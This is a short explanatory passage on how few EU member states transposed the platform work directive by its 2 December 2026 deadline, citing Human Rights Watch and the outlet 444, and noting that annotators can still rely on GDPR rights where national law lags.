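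Most member states failed to put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so, and reported that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. Lithuania had joined them by the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). A few other countries had laws that met parts of the directive. Where national law does not yet include the directive's additional rules, private platforms generally do not have to follow them, but annotators can still use their rights under the GDPR.
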